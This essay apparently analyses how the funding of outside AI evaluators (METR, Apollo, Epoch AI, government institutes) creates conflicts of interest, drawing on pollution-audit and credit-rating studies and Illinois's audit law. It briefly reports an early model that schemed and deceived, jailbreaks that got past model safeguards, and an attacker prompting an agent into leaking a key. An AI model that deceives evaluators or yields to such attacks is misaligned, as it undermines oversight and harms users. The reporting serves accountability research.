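A fee that depends on the outcome creates the most obvious conflict of interest. If a developer paid $200,000 for a test and another $50,000 if the model launched on time, an evaluator who reported a serious problem could lose the $50,000. A grant creates a subtler problem because it has no market price. A developer could give $1 million to an evaluator whose reports it liked, and nobody could show that the sum was too high.

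Apollo's rules, like OpenAI's, protect the current fee but not the next one. An evaluator that earns $200,000 per model from a developer with four releases a year can expect $2.4 million over three years, but all except the first $200,000 depends on the developer hiring it again. Excluding an employee who owns shares doesn't help, because the organisation itself wants the next contract. In an experiment with pollution auditors in India, changing who chose and paid the auditors changed what they reported.

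A paid evaluator can reduce this pressure by having many clients. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. If Anthropic paid Accenture $1 billion in fees over that period, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, would depend on those fees much more than its parent would.

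Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. A negative finding about Claude could therefore be awkward for Accenture's own business.

Evaluators that refuse fees have to find donors instead. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient. Donations can also come mostly from one source. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, earns some money from AI companies but relies mainly on gifts. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations with stated amounts totaling about $50 million since 2022, of which about $48 million came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

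### Why METR refuses, and how its rule changed

METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research it considers most promising and helps keep its work accurate. A developer that pays for a test usually has a say in what the evaluator tests, and would have had little reason to commission METR's 2025 trial, which found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

METR used to be less strict about gifts from AI companies' staff. In a 2025 fundraising post, *FYI*, it wrote that it had never accepted payment from leading AI companies for evaluations but was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It was open to donations from employees of those companies, provided the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

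By 2026 METR had stopped accepting these gifts. Its *Why donate?* rules out donations made "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" matter because many wealthy people give through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that make grants on the donor's advice. A donor who moves shares into such a fund no longer owns them but still influences where the money goes.

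The old limit would have let an evaluator with a budget of $20 million take almost $10 million from people whose wealth depended on the companies it assessed. The new rule probably costs METR a lot of money, since share sales have made many of those people rich. The rule's wording doesn't mention investors, or former employees who have kept their shares.

The Audacious Project, a funding initiative, raised about $38 million for a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

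Critics have traced some of METR's funding to Anthropic's investors. Gyges points out that METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded, and that Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR, but acknowledges having no proof. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) asks whether people would trust a similar arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry.

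This tie is weaker than a fee because Anthropic can't cancel a RAND grant. Donors could also push an evaluator towards alarming conclusions. Many of the charities that pay for AI evaluation do so because they fear a catastrophe, and a long run of reassuring reports would weaken their case for funding more.

### Free credits worth $600,000

A theft in March 2026 gave a rare sign of how much free access to AI models can be worth. METR (2026) disclosed that one of its researchers had been running AI agents on a personal server behind a login page. A bug in the software, which the researcher had written with AI, silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server and prompted an agent to reveal the key to METR's account for public models.

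Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own experiments use so much computing and produce so many spurious errors. METR wasn't paying for the credits, so its budget didn't limit their use, and at the time there was no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

The $600,000 is what the thief used, and METR itself may use more or less. Epoch AI received a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026, and METR's investigation at OpenAI that summer used about $400,000 of free access. METR describes its use of free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for their models, as "significant", but its funding page doesn't list their value or how much came from each company.

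Gyges argues that an evaluator that relies on free tokens isn't financially independent, because tokens are the main product AI companies sell. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, and supplying them probably costs a developer less than the list price. But an evaluator that lost $5 million worth of free tokens would have to raise $5 million or run fewer tests, just as it would if it lost a $5 million fee.

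An evaluator could buy its credits at list price, with donors funding the purchase as they did for Epoch. It would then no longer accept credits as a gift from AI companies, but it would still depend on those companies for early access.

### FrontierMath and the undisclosed funder

Epoch AI's work for OpenAI became controversial because the contract kept the funding secret. In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original, very difficult mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped create. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2%. At about the same time, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper.

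In January 2025 an Epoch contractor using the name Meemi complained on LessWrong that many contributors hadn't known about OpenAI's role. They had been careful to keep the problems confidential so that AI companies couldn't train on them. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's funding or its access to the data until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it hadn't named the company. Besiroglu called this a mistake and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

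OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch later said it was withholding the solutions to 50 problems so it could check OpenAI's results independently.

A company with the answers can inflate its score without training on them. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each able to solve 20% of such problems on average, and scores them all on 250 problems. If their results vary independently, the best will score about 24% by luck, and the developer could release that version and advertise its score. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders couldn't judge the risk until they knew what OpenAI had seen.

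In April 2025 Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. This didn't prove OpenAI's figure false, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different selection of problems. But Epoch still published a result that was unflattering to a client.

Epoch AI now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to data. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. It also aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid accidentally subsidising its clients. OpenAI has hired it again, including for a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data. Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have also been clients.

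The secrecy seems to have done more harm than the payment. If Epoch had named its funder at the start, mathematicians who objected to working for OpenAI could have declined, and readers of the o3 announcement would have known that OpenAI already held most of the answers.

### Government testers

Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so they don't have to find clients or donors. But they need a developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

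AISI tests AI systems for misuse, including help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It also tests for effects on society and the dangers of systems that act on their own. It publishes some of its results but withholds commercial secrets, information that bears on national security, and details of its methods that could help a developer game the tests.

AISI has also sometimes withheld the names of the models it tested. In May 2024 it published tests of five models, identifying them only by colours and not naming the companies that made them. All five were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get past their safeguards. Withholding names lets a tester that relies on companies' goodwill publish bad news without singling anyone out, but customers then don't know which product to avoid.

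The two governments' testers were more specific in November 2024, when they published a joint assessment of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers tried publicly known methods of getting past the model's built-in safeguards, and most attempts succeeded.

CAISI was much harsher about the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common attack, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission to test them and had no access to lose. But although taxpayers fund CAISI, it belongs to a government that wants American AI companies to stay ahead.

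AISI can tell a government about a finding without a company's approval, which a private evaluator may need. Ministers can act on a result the public never sees, but outsiders then can't tell whether they did.

### Shares, spouses and job offers

An organisation can refuse every payment and still assign an evaluator with a personal stake. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Under its policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, METR should write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less.

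Because the test has no fixed list of conflicts, it covers personal ties, such as a housemate, as well as financial ones, such as shares. However, METR applies the test to itself, and people who have spent years in a small field may not realise how its friendships look to outsiders.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a more mechanical checklist, AEF-1, in which it asks whether anyone on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that someone who left the company last month, or has an offer to join it next month, could truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

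A former OpenAI employee contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR had told readers more than the checklist required.

An evaluator who hopes to work for an AI company can have a lot of money at stake even if she owns no shares in it. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies, so much of the difference in pay is probably equity. An evaluator earning $400,000 might hope for a company job with the same salary plus $600,000 a year in shares, or an extra $2.4 million over four years. If a harsh report cut her chance of getting the job from 50% to 40%, it would cost her $240,000 on average. A harsh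 report could also improve her chances, if the company wanted to hire people who find serious problems.

Evaluators' family ties can also create conflicts of interest. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. That timing rules out a conflict from board service during the investigation, but not from earlier discussions about joining, and nothing public indicates whether there were any.

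Gyges would apply auditors' rules to METR, and those rules generally treat having lived with or dated someone under audit as a conflict of interest. METR discloses its staff's social ties only in general terms, so readers can't tell how close a particular evaluator is to the people she assesses. Publishing the details would invade people's privacy, but METR could instead state how many members of each evaluation team live with, or are related to, someone at the company.

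AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from leading AI companies are well suited to evaluating models. But barring evaluators only from assessing a recent employer or a spouse's company would lose much less expertise than banning everyone with past ties.

A tie to a competitor can make an evaluator too harsh. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, an AI research company, would assess it from inside. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing product discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

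Epoch AI invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It argues that any gains would give it more money in scenarios where its work matters most. That is a reasonable hedge, but it means Epoch benefits when the AI industry as a whole does well.

### Findings under each kind of funding

No published study appears to compare what paid and unpaid evaluators find when they test the same AI model. Adverse findings have become public under every funding arrangement. For example, Apollo normally charges for its evaluations, and Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived at high rates.

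| Evaluator | Main source of support | An adverse finding that became public |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Fees from clients | An early Claude Opus 4 was too deceptive to release |
| Epoch AI | Donations, with some fees from AI companies | The public version of o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath, well below OpenAI's announced 25% |
| METR | Donations and free credits | Anthropic's evidence on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion |
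| US AI Safety Institute | Taxes | Known attacks usually got past the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

These findings can't show which evaluator is the most candid, because each concerns a different model and a different question. Counting adverse reports would also be unreliable without a large sample. If unpaid evaluators reached adverse findings in 40% of assessments and paid ones in 30%, a study would need about 356 assessments of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Even a large sample could be biased, because developers may choose different evaluators for different models.

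An experiment would be more practical. Researchers could give several hundred qualified reviewers the same test transcripts, have a developer choose and pay a random half of them while a foundation paid the rest, and compare how serious each group considered the same behaviour.

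## Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat pollution experiment and credit ratings

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AI evaluators, but economists have run a similar one on pollution auditors in India. A simple model of repeat business shows what the economists were trying to change.

### A client worth $30,000

Suppose an auditor finds that a factory pollutes more than the law allows. She expects to earn $30,000 in profit from this client over the next few years. Reporting the violation makes the client 60 percentage points more likely to replace her, which costs her $18,000 on average.

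If she falsely reports that the factory meets the limit, she may lose her licence, which would cost her $200,000. The regulator re-checks only 2% of reports. If a check always exposes a false report, lying costs her $4,000 on average and still leaves her $14,000 better off. The table changes one term at a time.

| Arrangement | Average cost of honesty | Average cost of lying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
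| The client chooses and pays her, and the regulator checks 2% of reports | $18,000 | $4,000 | Lying |
| A central fund pays her, but the client still chooses | $18,000 | $4,000 | Lying |
| The regulator chooses her, but the client still pays | $0 | $4,000 | Honesty |
| The client chooses and pays her, but the regulator checks 20% of reports | $18,000 | $40,000 | Honesty |

In this model, changing only who pays the auditor makes no difference, because a client that chooses its auditor can still replace it. Paying from a central fund would also stop the client from withholding this year's fee until it likes the report, but the model does not include that effect.

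If the regulator chooses the auditor, the auditor loses $4,000 less by reporting honestly, but a client could offset that with a $5,000 bribe. If the regulator also checked 20% of reports, the bribe would have to exceed $40,000, so the two reforms work better together.

Losing a client hurts an auditor financially if she can't immediately replace it with an equally profitable one. *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, a statistical summary of earlier studies, describes the standard explanation for this loss, which DeAngelo proposed in 1981. A new auditor must spend money learning the client's business, and the client also faces switching costs. The existing auditor can therefore charge more than the work costs her, and she loses that extra profit if the client leaves.

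### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a system the state's High Court introduced in 1996, each plant hired and paid a private firm to audit it every year. The auditors visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the state regulator.

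Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that audit reports were unreliable, even though a firm could lose its certification for false reports and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements and inventing the results.

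The researchers worked with the regulator to change four terms for 233 plants, which they had picked at random:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
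- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the ordinary system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
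|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-measured readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the ordinary system reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles. When the colleges re-measured, 59% of the readings were above the limit. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below it, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

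The re-measured figures did not cluster there, as they would have if plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to pass. The reform reduced the clustering in auditors' reports but did not end it.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. They reported more violations at plants under the reformed system than at plants under the ordinary one, so the reform didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms. This is unusually direct evidence that the terms of the work changed what auditors reported.

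Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the reformed plants. A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary. For organic pollution in waste water that got no further treatment after leaving the plant, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the entire legal limit of 30.

Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations, which gave a plant slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest report. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off electricity, in over 70% of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its responses to readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

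### What the experiment can't separate

These results don't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the reformed plants got all four changes together. In the model, random assignment alone is enough to give auditors more reason to report honestly, and so is checking 20% of reports. The central pool could therefore have contributed nothing to the improvement.

Testing every combination of the four changes would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and groups that small would not have given useful estimates. Some combinations would also have made little sense. Duflo and colleagues point out that without random assignment of auditors, plants would still shop for a lenient one even if a pool paid the fee.

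Two comparisons suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered in their own right, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. At ordinary plants, audit firms reported more accurately after the colleges had re-measured pollution at one of their clients.

Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have achieved much, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. But higher pay may have made the checks more effective by giving auditors more to lose.

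The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they checked. A tentative estimate put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant, including pollution-control equipment, and its benefits at $7,300.

### When Standard and Poor's began charging issuers

The history of credit ratings is a clearer example of a change in who pays. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and a better rating usually means a lower interest rate. In an issuer-pays arrangement, the company that issues the bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it.

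Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but its competitor Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the gap to test whether S&P became more generous when it started charging issuers. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. If companies had become safer after 1974, both agencies should have raised their ratings, so that alone would not explain a rise at S&P relative to Moody's.

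S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's on average before July 1974, but the difference disappeared afterwards. According to Jiang, Stanford and Xie's summary (2011), S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The average issuer saved about 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year.

S&P's ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, which was for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or with lower credit quality. The repeat-business model would predict this pattern. But the switch changed more than who paid S&P, because it also made issuers the customers S&P needed to keep.

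Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties (2014)* studied the same switches and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. This may be because a company tells an agency more when the two have a contract. If so, S&P might have raised some ratings because it had learned something reassuring.

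Other research suggests that explanation doesn't account for every generous rating. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer agency relationships had better ratings than similar companies but didn't default less often. If the agencies had known something reassuring about these companies, fewer should have defaulted. A research summary from the journal Review of Finance describes a study in which agencies gave the most optimistic ratings to whichever type of debt earned them the most.

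Charging investors doesn't guarantee neutral ratings either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those bonds but face rules that make holding poorly rated ones expensive, so a generous rating helps them.

The favourable findings are still relevant to AI, because outside evaluators also learn more when a developer cooperates. A paid contract could make a report both better informed and more lenient. Measuring how well an evaluator ranks models by risk, and separately whether she rates them all as too safe, would help to distinguish these effects, because her ranking could improve while she was still too generous to every model.

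### Bias in people who mean to be honest

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most biased financial auditors don't know they are biased, unlike an auditor who invents a pollution reading. They describe a process of "moral seduction", in which small pressures build up and bias a professional's judgement. People look harder for evidence that supports a convenient conclusion and examine unwelcome evidence more critically.

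Some accounting scandals may develop over several years. In the first year, an auditor accepts a practice at the edge of the rules. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was doubtful. By the third year, the auditor approves something clearly wrong and hopes the client will fix it, and by the fourth, the auditor is helping to hide it. This is a hypothesis about cases such as Enron, not a finding from company records.

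People are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. That could matter when an AI evaluator reviews a company's risk report instead of writing her own. METR's reviews of Anthropic are some evidence against both effects, since METR accepted a staff survey as weak support in March 2026 but rejected it as the main support in May.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five difficult cases in which the rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company whose accounts they were reviewing had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, while those working for the investor approved them 21% of the time.

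No money depended on the answers, and the consent form had warned the auditors that the study was about independence and bias. Even so, an imaginary client had a modest effect on their answers. A second measure, the auditors' own valuations, didn't differ reliably between the two groups.

In a second experiment, members of the public acted as advisers to the buyer or the seller of a company. They then privately estimated its value and earned a bonus if their estimate was close to an expert panel's average of $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers believed their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts'.

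The bias appeared even among advisers on a fixed fee, who gained nothing by favouring their side. Moore and colleagues found no reliable difference in bias between a fixed fee, a fee that depended on the sale price, and the hope of future business. But they had only 56 advisers across the three groups, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of payment.

If an evaluator doesn't know that she is biased, a threat to punish false reports will do little to correct her. The repeat-business model describes an evaluator who weighs the consequences of lying, but she doesn't think she is lying. In 2000, a representative of the American accounting profession told regulators, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being," and may have sincerely believed it.

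Clients can also get lenient reports without changing anyone's judgement. Suppose ten evaluators honestly rate a model's danger as 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7 out of ten, an average of 5. If the developer rehires only the five who gave the lowest ratings, the average falls to 3.8. A rule against false reporting would not help, because every rating is honest, but taking the choice of evaluators away from the developer would.

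### Studies of audit fees that disagree

Accounting researchers have spent decades looking for signs that fees corrupt financial audits. Much of their work concerns non-audit fees, which clients pay their auditor for services such as consulting and tax advice. By 1999 these services brought in 66% of the revenue of the major American accounting firms, so a firm that upset an audit client could lose much more than the audit fee.

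A 2002 study by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies that paid their auditors higher fees for non-audit services did more to inflate their reported profits. The drafters of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act relied on this study, and the Act banned auditors from selling many of those services to audit clients. At least three later papers challenged the finding.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, looked instead at going-concern opinions, an auditor's warnings that a client may not survive. An auditor afraid of losing a client should issue fewer of them. They found no link between these warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. They argued that auditors fear lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than they want the fees. In the model, this would mean the cost of being caught is far above $200,000.

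In Australia, however, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors gave fewer of these warnings to distressed clients that paid higher non-audit fees.

*Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* combined the published results and found that higher non-audit fees went with worse financial reports. But the correlation was only 0.02, so differences in fees account for about 0.04% of the differences in quality. The studies measured quality in very different ways, which may have hidden a stronger link. Vortelinos (2025), in *External Audit Quality*, still calls the concept contested.

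These results are weaker evidence for the safety of client-paid audits than they appear. Nearly all the companies in these studies chose and paid their own auditors, so the research compares larger fees with smaller ones. If being hired by the client makes every auditor slightly lenient, comparing their fees won't reveal it. A tiny average effect can also coexist with rare, very costly failures, such as WorldCom, which had to reduce its reported profits by $9 billion.

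Nelson, an accounting scholar, wanted more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform. The Gujarat experiment later produced the kind of data that was missing, but for pollution rather than company accounts.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

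Gujarat's reform depended on being able to repeat an auditor's measurements. A college could take another sample from the same chimney and compare it with a fixed legal limit. Some AI findings can be checked in a similar way, and in one respect the check is better, because smoke disperses but a developer can keep a version of a model unchanged. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends tying each finding to a specific version and use, which would make such checks easier.

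In the invented virus study, another team could recruit new volunteers and count how many succeed with the same model, but the count would vary by chance. If the true success rate were 70%, two honest studies of 12 novices each would differ by at least two successes about half the time. Re-checking many reports could expose an evaluator who is consistently too lenient, but it could seldom show that a single report was dishonest.

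The conclusion people draw from the count is harder to check. No law sets the number of successful novices at which a model becomes too dangerous, and experts can disagree about whether 10 out of 12 amounts to meaningful help. In May 2026, METR and Anthropic agreed on the overall risk but disagreed about whether the evidence supported that conclusion. A bonus for accurate judgements would need an agreed right answer. If the bonus rewarded agreement with a second panel, evaluators might try to guess what the panel would say.

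Clustering is also hard to detect with so few AI reports. Many of the invented readings in Gujarat fell just below the limit, and the researchers had more than 500 pairs of readings from the ordinary plants alone. Anthropic's private estimate that AI had sped up its research by a factor of just under two was also close to a warning threshold of two, but a single figure can't show whether anyone adjusted it to stay below the threshold.

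Random assignment requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them volunteered than the experiment needed. AI evaluators are far fewer and more specialised. Apollo Research, for example, studies scheming, so a regulator couldn't sensibly assign it to a test of virology. Learning a company's systems also takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields an assignment might have to last longer than a year.

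In a small field, everyone knows everyone else's record, so an evaluator caught slanting a report would lose the trust of governments, donors and other developers. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may work better where there are few auditors, but note that it didn't keep credit ratings or company audits reliable in the United States, where a handful of firms dominated both.

The bunched readings in Gujarat came from auditors who often hadn't taken the measurements, and nothing comparable is known among AI evaluators. The risk with AI evaluators is closer to the one in the experiments with accountants, a slight bias in judgements on which honest people could disagree. The 23-point fall in false reports is therefore a poor guide to how much the same reforms would change AI evaluation.

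Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than who pays her. METR already refuses fees, but a developer can still decline to give it early access to the next AI model (the second row of the model's table). Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund would leave developers with that power unless someone else also selected the evaluator and guaranteed her access.

Better reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. An adverse finding about an AI model rarely leads to such a penalty. More candid evaluators would give the public and governments better information, but a developer that expected no consequences could still release the model unchanged.

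## Illinois's audit law and proposals to pay auditors from a common fund

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed safety reporting duties on developers, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to add compulsory independent audits. Developers covered by the law will no longer be able to avoid scrutiny by declining to invite evaluators. They will still choose and pay their auditors, however, as factories in Gujarat did when their auditors made up pollution readings.

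### What the auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, applies the audit rule to large frontier developers, which it defines by the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. Each developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. As in California, it must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has met these requirements.

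The Act requires an audit of the company's compliance but doesn't require the auditor to test any model. An auditor might compare the company's virus study with its system card, but she doesn't have to repeat the study. She must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for AI. The company has to pick an auditor with relevant expertise, but it doesn't need the state to approve its choice and can use the same firm every year.

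The Illinois Act's audit rules forbid a company to hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest in the other party", and they forbid payment that depends on the results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes the Illinois auditors as "financially independent", a phrase the audit rules don't use.

The Act doesn't define a financial interest. Shares would almost certainly count, but the hope of next year's fee probably wouldn't, because the Act expressly allows the developer to pay the auditor. It is less clear whether the ban covers an auditor that receives free computing credits, or one whose own business relies on the developer's model, as Accenture's does on Claude Code. It is also unclear whether an audit firm's employee could own $2 million of the developer's shares, because the ban applies to "the third party"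 and doesn't mention its staff. The audit report must at least disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone involved in the audit.

### Who sees the report, and who may report to the state

The auditor delivers her report to the company. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself, and may remove only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must normally describe what it removed and why.

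Officials would struggle to check whether the company had followed that rule, because the Act entitles them only to the redacted report. But another clause exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation.

The auditor has a right to see everything reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the company may restrict her note-taking, impose confidentiality and require her to work on its premises. The Act gives her no right to publish her own version or to challenge a redaction.

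The Illinois law also doesn't clearly protect an auditor's employee who goes to the state. Its whistleblower section covers the same safety staff as SB 53 and doesn't mention auditors' staff. She could argue that the section covers her because her job also involves assessing AI risks. But the rules on workplace notices and internal reporting channels suggest that legislators had the developer's own staff in mind.

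Illinois's general Whistleblower Act still applies and might protect an auditor from her own employer, but it wouldn't oblige the developer to hire her firm again. Even the developer's own safety staff would need to rely on other laws for a remedy, because the audit law sets no penalty for retaliation and creates no private right to sue.

### The virus study under Illinois law

Suppose the developer in the virus example releases its model in February 2028 with a system card that contradicts the study. The auditor arrives in November and finds the study in the company's files. She can report that the card was misleading, though the company has the same good-faith defence as in California.

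By then the public has had the model for nine months. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to *Key Institutional Considerations*, so the developer may have released four more. If staff never ran the study or never wrote it up, the auditor has nothing to compare with the card.

The company can also choose an auditor who is unlikely to object. Suppose any one auditor has a 60% chance of calling the card misleading, and the company sounds out three before hiring the most lenient. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all three would object is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The company has cut its risk of an adverse finding by almost two-thirds, even though every auditor is honest. Banks shopped around in the same way before the 2008 financial crisis, going to another credit rating agency when one wouldn't give a bundle of mortgages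 a top rating.

### Rules in California, Washington and Europe

| Measure | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Annual audits of large developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | None for developers; evaluators may apply for official recognition |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
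| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026, still a bill in October | Assessments of very large developers every six months |
| EU code of practice | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Independent outside assessments in specified circumstances |

California has started by creating a way to recognise auditors, without requiring developers to hire them. Under SB 813, an organisation can ask the state's Government Operations Agency to recognise it as an independent verification organisation if it shows "expertise, independence, and documented methods".

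The FRONTIER AI Act would make assessment compulsory and have the Department of Commerce license the evaluators. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a separate federal draft, would also give licensed evaluators immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Immunity would remove one reason to soften a report, but it would also lower the risk of being sued for careless work.

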